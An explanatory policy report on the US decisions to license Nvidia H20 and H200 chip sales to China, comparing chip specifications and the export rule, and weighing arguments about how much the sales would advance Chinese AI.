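# How much Nvidia H20 and H200 sales to China would advance Chinese AI

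## The two chips and the decisions to license them

The H20 and the H200 are data-centre processors from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H200, released in 2024, is the best chip of that generation. The H20 is a much slower version that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers within the limits of US export rules. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in December President Donald Trump announced that the H200 could be sold there too. Supporters and critics of these decisions disagree about how far the sales would advance Chinese AI. Much of the disagreement is about quantities: how many chips China would get, what each one can do, what Chinese buyers would have had anyway, and how much progress a given amount of extra computing power produces.

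### Why the United States controls AI chips

Building and running a large AI model mostly involves multiplying matrices, which Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do far faster than ordinary processors. The processing power available for this work is usually called compute. Developers with more compute can train bigger models, try out more ideas and serve more users, so a government that withholds chips from a rival country limits, to some degree, what that country's developers can do.

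The present controls began in October 2022, when the Biden administration cut China off from high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. The aim, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, was to keep the most advanced processing power away from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. A year later the Commerce Department widened the rules, and American vendors had to apply for special licences or slow their chips down before shipping them. Nvidia made the H20 by slowing its chips down. Officials did not treat this as evasion. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said American firms "can, will and should sell" less powerful AI chips to China while keeping the best for the United States and its allies.

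The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that Chinese AI companies themselves call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress.

A company can export a controlled chip if it gets a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The decision depends heavily on the standard of review. The bureau starts from a refusal under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each application on its facts under "case-by-case" review. The January 2026 change was mostly a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

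### What the specifications measure

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using huge quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. The chip first processes the user's input ("prefill"), then generates the output piece by piece ("decode").

Training and prefill require a lot of arithmetic, so their speed usually depends on how fast the chip can calculate. Decode requires comparatively little arithmetic but repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, so its speed depends on how fast the chip can read them. A chip can therefore be poor at training and still good at inference, which is roughly true of the H20.

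FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's calculating speed; a teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion of them. The figure means little without the number format, because a chip works faster but less accurately when it stores each number in fewer bits. A chip can use 16 bits, 8 bits (the format FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Hopper chips support formats down to FP8, and Blackwell, the next generation, supports formats down to FP4. Late in 2025 developers were still training most models in 16-bit formats, with 8-bit training in early adoption and no flagship model known to have used FP4, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

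American export rules try to get round the problem of formats with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The legal definition is in the annex to a presidential proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the TFLOP/s figure on a datasheet. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

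*NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H200 at 1,979 TFLOP/s at FP8 and 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Multiplying the first figure by 8 gives 15,832, and multiplying the second by 16 gives 15,824. Bernstein Research also calculated 15,832 and placed the H200 above every Chinese chip then on the market, in a report covered by the South China Morning Post.

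AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and connect to it over a very wide channel. The relevant measure is bandwidth, the number of terabytes the chip can move between memory and processor each second. Memory has become the bottleneck because it improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

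### How the chips compare

The table compares the two licensed chips with the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip at the time of the H200 decision, and the Ascend 910C, then the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | $11,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | $25,000–30,000 |
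| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 54,000 (36,000 at FP8) | 8.0 | $40,000–54,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 12,000 | 3.2 | $22,000–26,000 |

The speeds for the H20 and the B300 come from the Institute for Progress. The institute lists the B300's speed for an eight-chip server, so the figure here is divided by eight. The 910C's row is calculated from the institute's finding that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more bandwidth than the 910C. These figures probably overstate how well the Huawei chip performs in practice, since the institute describes the chip's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

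The prices are much less certain than the other figures. The institute uses $11,500 per H20 to convert Nvidia's sales into chip numbers. The lower H200 price comes from Chinese media reports that a cluster of eight costs about $200,000. These were relayed by the trade site Wccftech and are thin evidence. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, implies the upper price. It estimates that a 25% fee on 900,000 chips would raise $6.75 billion, which works out to $30,000 per chip. The B300 and 910C prices are calculated from ratios. The Institute for Progress estimates that an H200 delivers 70% as much FP8 speed per dollar as a B300, which makes the B300 about 1.6 times as expensive, though cloud rental rates suggest a multiple nearer 1.8. The 910C's price works out to just under nine-tenths of the H200's.

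The H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on like-for-like FP8 figures (1,979 against 296 TFLOP/s). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a consistent figure of "over six times". The Institute for Progress gives "almost 6x", which is slightly lower than its own specifications imply. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), from the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, gives 13 times because it compares 296 TFLOP/s for the H20 with 3,958 for the H200, double the like-for-like figure.

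The ratio of 13 is wrong because it compares speeds measured in different ways. Recent Nvidia chips have a feature called structured sparsity, which lets them skip zeros and doubles their nominal speed if at least two of every four numbers in a block are zero. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure. The H200's 3,958 is the sparse speed, exactly twice its dense speed of 1,979, while the H20's 296 is a dense speed. The ratio is 6.7 if both speeds are dense or both are sparse. Export rules use the dense figure because the legal definition of TPP counts only dense operations.

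The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but more than 80% of its memory bandwidth, so it falls much further behind in training than in decode. The B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H200 at FP8, but its TPP is 3.4 times as high because TPP fully counts its FP4 arithmetic, which developers were barely using in 2025.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 announcement

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, reports that the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". The requirement was based on bandwidth, the H20's strong point, and not on arithmetic speed. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. Officials said they imposed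 it because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

In practice, the license requirement stopped H20 sales to China. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and recorded a $4.5 billion charge in its results for the quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

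The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. AMD received the same assurance. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) called this a "dramatic reversal". The decision followed heavy lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and came during a truce in the US-China trade war.

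In August the administration asked for 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales, but the arrangement never took a clear legal form. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors late that month that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). The company warned in a filing that any such request might expose it to litigation. A few Chinese customers had licences by then, according to Fortune (2025), but Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July.

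Nvidia also wanted to sell China a newer chip. In August Trump suggested that he was open to a reduced version of Blackwell for China, and Huang called the idea "a real possibility". The candidate was the B30A, which by reported specifications would have half the B300's performance at half its price. In October the Institute for Progress (2025) estimated that it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. Trump turned it down in November, saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips.

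The refusal to license the B30A looks less decisive given that he approved the H200 a month later. With half the B300's figures, the B30A has about 2,250 TFLOP/s at FP8, only 14% more than the H200, and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, less than the H200's 4.8 TB/s. The B30A's large advantage is in FP4, which the H200 doesn't support. The Council on Foreign Relations also noted that the H200 was more capable than the B30A by one metric.

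Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China, and AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

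### The January 2026 rule

On 13 January 2026, the Commerce Department turned the announcement into a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect two days later without a period of public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended it in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by arguing that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

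The rule moves certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 is well below both limits, while the B300 exceeds both. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the performance gap between the chips the United States withholds and those it allows fell from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures are close to the ratios of the B300's TPP to that of the H20 and the H200, respectively, so they also count Blackwell's FP4 performance in full.

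The new standard applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from a third country and sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China and Macau remain under the presumption of denial. Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, and exporters must certify several things to qualify for the review.

**The 50% cap** limits exports of a chip to China to half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. The cap therefore rises with each further American sale. The rule's preamble counts shipments in units and the regulation counts them in TPP, but both give the same limit for a single model such as the H200. CNAS estimated the cap at just under 900,000 H200-equivalents in January 2026 for the H200 and MI325X combined.

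Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the testing in the United States, and it can't hold a stake in any party to the deal. It can test a representative sample of its choosing instead of every chip.

**End users.** Military and military-intelligence users, and anyone working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, may not receive the chips or use them remotely through a cloud service. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its customers. The exporter must submit a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless the bureau agrees.

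**American supply.** The exporter certifies that the sales will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

The certifications are detailed, but the bureau's means of checking them are weak. CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, and its case is strong on end users. Chips can change hands once inside China, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the military and security services. In 2024, researchers also found that Huawei had probably used another firm, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. IAPS adds that threatening to refuse future sales does little to deter a buyer who can get hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction. On supply, an American customer could complain if its order were delayed,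 but the bureau does not see the foundries' order books, and TSMC's chief executive had already said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand.

The cap is easier to enforce than the other conditions because Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold and must report the number to the bureau. But officials can rewrite the rule or approve exports above the threshold, so CNAS reads the cap as a statement of current policy more than a hard constraint.

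### The 25% tariff

Trump imposed the fee separately from the rule, in a proclamation he signed the next day, 14 January. The proclamation used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds, to put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), names the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

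The import tariff is in effect a 25% export fee on H200s sold to China. Foundries outside the United States make the H200, so a chip bound for China must first enter the country for testing, and it incurs the tariff on arrival. Chips that stay in the country for certain uses, including data centres, research, repairs and start-ups, are exempt. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

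CNAS suggests that the detour may be a way around the constitutional bar on taxing exports. IAPS doubts that it would survive in court, but notes that Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, gain from the sales. The tariff is still more definite than the unwritten 15% arrangement of the previous August.

The tariff also suggests which chips the administration meant to let through. It applies only within two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one covering the H200 and the other the MI325X. The older H100 qualifies for case-by-case review under the Commerce rule, but its memory bandwidth falls below the bands, so the government would collect no tariff on it. Both CNAS and IAPS infer that officials intended to approve only the two chips subject to the tariff. Sales also depended on China letting the chips in, and by mid-January Chinese customs authorities had reportedly told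 their agents that H200s were not permitted to enter the country.

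## The case that the sales would erode the American lead

The fullest case against the sales comes from Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy and is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Janet Egan and James Sanders, who analysed the January rule for CNAS, and the Institute for Progress argue along the same lines. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

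1. Compute is what Chinese AI developers lack most. McGuire puts this most strongly, and several Chinese developers agree with him.
2. China can't make enough AI chips to meet its own demand. McGuire and the Institute for Progress both argue this from estimates of factory output.
3. American chips therefore add to China's total compute instead of replacing Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress spells this out, and McGuire, Egan and Sanders count the chips the same way.
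4. More compute produces better models and wider use of them. All of these critics hold this.
5. So the sales shorten the American lead.

The four premises are empirical, but some are easier to test than others. The first is hard to test because a lab that is short of chips may be short of other things too. Production figures bear on the second, and evidence that Chinese companies cut their orders from Huawei when Nvidia chips arrived would count against the third. Researchers can test part of the fourth by measuring how much models improve with training compute. The conclusion compares the American lead with and without the sales, so it depends on a hypothetical, because nobody can observe the same Chinese industry both with and without the H200.

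### What Chinese developers say they lack

In McGuire's version of the first premise, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing hardware is the only American advantage. David Feith (2026) of the Hudson Institute was more cautious in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, calling compute "likely" to be the decisive factor. In CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen ranked denying China chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant American move in the AI competition so far.

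The strongest testimony for the critics' case comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company known for cheap, openly released models. In July 2024 he told an offshoot of the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. In the same interview he estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because weaker model design and training methods doubled the compute required and poorer use of data doubled it again. In 2024, at least, China was behind in algorithms as well as chips, and its weaker algorithms made the shortage of chips more damaging. McGuire also cites DeepSeek's December 2025 technical paper on its V3.2 model as an acknowledgement that compute was the company's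 biggest constraint.

Liang returned to the subject at a meeting with investors in May 2026. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him as saying that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", and the Chinese outlet Yicai saw minutes of the meeting. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had paused a new fundraising round. It paused partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his remarks, which makes it more likely that the transcript is at least roughly right.

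In the leaked version, Liang says that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips, most of them newly arrived. Training a model as big as the largest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips, not counting any chips needed for research. He says the shortage exists because Chinese companies can't buy enough chips and because they invest less capital than American companies do. Only the first reason is clearly a result of export controls. Liang was also speaking to people whose money he wanted to spend on chips, so he had a reason to stress how badly he needed them.

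Other statements are second-hand. Pottinger (2026), deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee about a summit of Chinese AI researchers at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. By his account, Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20% or less, because of the compute gap. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that "the gap" might be widening, though the quoted words don't specify a gap in compute. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the main bottleneck was production capacity, including the equipment and software China needs to make its own chips. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Michael Horowitz and McGuire attribute a similar complaint about chips to China's premier, Li Qiang.

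### Why Chinese factories can't fill the gap

The second premise is that China struggles to make advanced AI chips itself. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and McGuire thinks this has left it stuck at the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory. McGuire quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in 2025 but had only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

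McGuire multiplied estimates of each company's output by the TPP of its chips. He was deliberately generous to Huawei, assuming it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei's total processing power still came to only about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress similarly put Chinese output at 1–2% of American output in 2026.

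McGuire's percentages somewhat understate Huawei's position because TPP counts Blackwell's FP4 speed in full. He estimates that the best American chip is about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one, but at 8 bits the B300 is about three times as fast as the Ascend 910C. Huawei's share would still be in single digits after a correction of that size.

His claim that Chinese production grows linearly while demand grows exponentially is weaker. His own median projection has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027, which is not linear growth. His comparison with training requirements does hold up. By his figures, the compute used in a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, much faster than Huawei's projected output.

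McGuire predicted from Huawei's own roadmap that its 2026 chips would be less powerful than its 910C. Feith testified in June 2026 that the first of them, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. This is consistent with McGuire's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the 910C also lagged behind the H100.

### Why the critics count every exported chip as extra

The core of the third premise is that if Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, they will buy everything Huawei makes and H200s as well. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing would protect Huawei's sales anyway, by telling some buyers to use domestic chips and restricting foreign ones in critical infrastructure. Chinese chipmakers would not slow their expansion either, because the government wants self-sufficiency regardless of US export policy. On this reasoning, Huawei's output would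 be the same with or without the sales.

How much compute the sales would add depends on how many chips China gets. McGuire assumed three million H200s in 2026 and concluded that China would acquire more compute that year than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. He wrote before the January rule, which capped sales at less than a third of the number he assumed.

The critics also reject the idea that the sales would hold back Chinese chipmaking by keeping developers on Nvidia's software. In CNAS (2025), Egan called it an "illusion" that chip sales could trap China in the American technology ecosystem. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at CFR, thinks Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and replace it later.

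The sales could also reduce the supply of AI chips to the United States. H200s and Blackwells need the same foundry process, packaging capacity and memory. Egan and Sanders report that SK Hynix, which controls about 60% of the HBM market, had sold its entire output through 2026, while Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its core customers' demand. If suppliers can't expand, a batch of H200s for China means fewer Blackwells for the United States and its allies. The January rule's supply certification covers American customers but not allies.

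### How more compute helps, and why it may compound

Critics don't think the H200's age matters much, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50% higher cost. McGuire wrote that if three million H200s were divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, each company could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest in operation at the time. Under the January cap, an equal split would give each company a little over 220,000 H200s, somewhat fewer than the 275,000 needed to match Colossus.

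More chips also allow wider deployment. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that H200s would let Chinese labs serve models at a scale they can't currently manage. McGuire expects effects outside China too. He found no large AI data centre abroad that a Chinese company owned and ran, but he fears an "AI Belt and Road" in which Chinese firms offer cheap, subsidised computing to developing countries. The January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned sites abroad, but CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* points out that Chinese companies could get around this by using the H200s at home and sending Chinese chips overseas.

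The critics' larger claim is that an advantage in compute this year helps a country gain a further advantage next year, through three mechanisms.

**Experiments.** Before a lab commits to a large training run, it tests ideas on smaller ones. A lab with more chips can test more ideas and find better methods, which make its later training more efficient. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's researchers can run fewer experiments and so get less practice, and he concludes that the gap in compute causes the gap in talent.

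**Revenue.** RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but its unit costs are higher and it spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales. An AI company with more compute can serve more customers and spend the proceeds on more compute. Liang says that at DeepSeek's prices, a server earns back its cost in about ten months. But he expects demand, not compute, to eventually limit sales to businesses, at which point extra chips would no longer add revenue.

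RAND treats AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on how much compute a country has. Some of these can do AI research. The Institute for Progress argues that if AI does more and more of this research, a lead in inference compute could be the key to a larger lead in capabilities. Chips that are good mainly at inference would then matter for developing models as well as serving them.

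The mechanisms are plausible, but the critics don't measure their strength, and a small compounding effect would make the case much weaker. RAND also gives a reason to doubt that total compute determines who has the best model. It predicted in spring 2025 that China would match American models that year despite having far fewer chips, because even American companies devote only a fraction of their compute to training frontier models. A country with much less compute can still concentrate enough of it on one project.

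In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that what matters in the near term is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one lab. He thought it could already match the American training clusters of the time, which had around 100,000 chips. He expects this strategy to fail later if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030.

If Harithas is right, the first H200s would help deployment and China's trailing labs more than they would improve the best Chinese model. They would matter more to the leading lab as training runs grew. China would still gain, but the gain might take a while to show up in comparisons of the two countries' best models.

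### Why a fixed delay could help China more over time

Egan and Sanders concede that the American lead in compute could grow even with the sales. If American compute keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed, the ratio of the first to the second will grow. The sales would then leave the lead smaller than it would otherwise be, but not smaller than it is now. They think this would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

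But the chips approved for export may change. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, report that the administration was planning to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". McGuire argued in December 2025 that this policy would become more generous every year, because American chips are improving faster than Chinese ones. A Chinese buyer compares an American chip with the Chinese chip it could buy instead, rather than with the newest American chip.

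The H200 has about a third more processing power than Huawei's 910C. If the delay later made the B300 eligible and Huawei had not improved on the 910C, the B300 would be three times as fast as Huawei's chip at 8 bits. Selling the B300 after the same delay would therefore give China a much larger improvement over its own chips than selling the H200. McGuire thought an 18-month policy could allow Blackwell sales as early as mid-2026, although no Chinese company planned to match the GB200, an early Blackwell product, before the end of the decade.

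The January rule sets fixed performance limits instead of an 18-month clock, so McGuire is objecting to the reported plan and to the precedent. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates that a million H200s would add 250% to the compute China would install in 2026 using only Chinese chips. Applying the same 50% formula to the GB300 a year later would add more than 1,000%. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the administration intends to sell chips, but they want the limit to depend on each country's total compute, so that a faster generation of chips would not automatically increase China's share.

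## The case that the sales do little harm or serve American interests

The most prominent defenders of the sales are President Trump, his commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Between them they make four claims:

- The licensed chips are well behind the best American ones, so selling them doesn't endanger the American lead.
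- Developers who buy Nvidia chips go on writing software for Nvidia chips, so sales keep Chinese AI dependent on an American company.
- Huawei loses the revenue that Chinese customers spend on Nvidia, and so improves its chips more slowly.
- Refusing to sell makes China self-sufficient sooner.

Only the argument about chip quality implies that the sales would have little effect on Chinese AI. The other three are about the chip market, and they are strongest if China buys many Nvidia chips, which would strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime. Anyone who relies on them accepts a gain for China now in return for a better American position later.

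Albergotti (2025) reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race is not sending chips to China* that White House officials expected the volume of H200s to be too low to matter. Officials also expected the sales to keep Chinese firms "hooked" and slow Huawei down. These expectations conflict, because a small supply might keep some Chinese engineers in practice with Nvidia's software but wouldn't take many orders away from Huawei.

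### The chips are behind the frontier

Lutnick gave the best-known version of this claim on CNBC in July 2025, when the administration let the H20 back into China, saying that "fourth best is where we've come out" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). The same day, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should not sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

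Trump made the same argument for the H200. In his December announcement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, he wrote that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon have its successor, Rubin, "neither of which are part of this deal". In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang stated the general principle that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

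The strongest version of this argument is that American labs would keep their lead. H200s would let Chinese labs do more than they can now, but American labs would be moving to better chips at the same time and buying them in larger numbers. The size of the American lead would depend on how outdated the H200 is and how many China buys.

Huang also argues that the sales do little harm because China already has enough compute to do what Americans fear. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, and that such capacity was abundant in China. He said Chinese companies could make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, because China has plenty of electricity and empty data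 centres that already have power. He described 7-nanometre chips, the kind China can make, as "essentially Hopper".

Patel replied that there was no threshold and that any extra compute helps, because it lets a lab train a better model sooner and run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He said Anthropic had reached this hacking capability first and was using the time to let American companies repair their software before it released the model. Huang objected that the same logic would justify withholding microprocessors or electricity.

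Huang's argument rebuts the view that export controls can stop China from ever building such a model, but it doesn't address Patel's question of how soon China would have one and how many copies it could run. When Patel pressed him on whether American hardware would prevent Chinese cyberattacks, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

Critics also object that Lutnick's ranking compares the chips only with other American products. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He is right about memory bandwidth, which is about 25% higher on the H20 than on Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the H20 has only a fifth of the 910C's arithmetic speed. The objection is much stronger against the H200, which beats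 the 910C on both measures.

### Sales keep Chinese developers on American software

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform the company has been building for about 20 years. Developers write their programs with its libraries and tune them to Nvidia hardware, so moving to another chip means redoing some of that work. Huang compared this to the hold x86 and Arm processor designs have on ordinary computing. He told Patel that half the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should not give them up.

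Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Quartz reported him as saying that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so American companies had to stay a step ahead of what it could build. The officials who spoke to Albergotti saw the planned 18-month delay as a way to continue this policy.

Huang also argues that the sales would help Nvidia win customers outside China. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and people all over the world run them. If developers build these models on Nvidia chips, the models will run best on those chips, which gives a buyer in the Middle East a reason to choose Nvidia. He told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's next model came out on Huawei first. The argument assumes quite a lot of Chinese success in AI, because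 the models have to be good enough for other countries to want them.

One reply is that large labs can switch chips. Patel and thezvi both pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang answered that switching takes a lot of work. He is probably right about small developers, who use whatever runs without trouble, but the Chinese companies that would buy most of the H200s are large and have the engineers to do it. Patel added that China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built strong competitors to both. Huang thought the comparison failed because drivers can easily change car brands.

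It is also hard to make China dependent on American chips when its government knows that is the aim. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark "insulting", and the effort to move away from foreign chips intensified afterward, according to a Financial Times report relayed by OODA Loop.

### Sales take revenue from Huawei

Sacks said in July 2025 that it was important for American companies to take market share from Huawei. A chipmaker pays for its next design with sales of the current one and learns what to fix from customers who use its chips heavily. When a large Chinese company chooses Nvidia, Huawei loses that revenue and feedback.

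The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Albergotti, applied the same reasoning to Nvidia. He wrote that the United States used to manage technology exports on a "sliding scale", which kept it dominant at the leading edge without creating room for foreign alternatives. He thought the chip controls had ended up in a "messy middle" that didn't stop Huawei from building systems that could train large language models but deprived an American company of revenue it would have spent on research. The loss to Nvidia may be smaller than he suggests because, as thezvi noted, Nvidia could already sell every chip it made, and sales to China carry a 25% fee.

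High estimates of Huawei's system performance and chip output apparently influenced the decision to allow H200 sales. White House officials concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and they expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to press reports quoted in a December letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). If they were right, Chinese companies would have plenty of chips without Nvidia, so H200s would mostly replace Huawei sales instead of adding to Chinese compute, and China would gain little in the near term.

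But CloudMatrix needs 384 Huawei chips to match the 72 Nvidia chips in an NVL72. That is more than five times as many, which is a serious problem for a country short of chips. Moolenaar replied in the same letter that Huawei's flagship chip was apparently not made in China, and that the evidence pointed to Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

Beijing can also protect Huawei's revenue by limiting H200 imports. When China hinted that it might do so, officials in Washington inferred that the Communist Party, like them, thought the imports would weaken the incentive to build Chinese chips. That inference is reasonable, but it also means the Chinese government has a motive to let in only enough H200s to cover what Huawei can't supply. In that case, the sales would add to Chinese compute without reducing Huawei's revenue much.

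### Refusing to sell speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency

Huang's main precedent is 5G, the mobile network technology. He told an audience in Washington on 3 December 2025, five days before the H200 announcement, that foreign policymakers thought they had isolated Huawei in China, where it had a billion phone users to itself. Huawei grew large in that market and then exported its equipment to countries in China's Belt and Road programme. He expects the same to happen with AI chips. In the transcript, CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he says people had expected Chinese AI to suffer without American chips and that this "absolutely has not happened".

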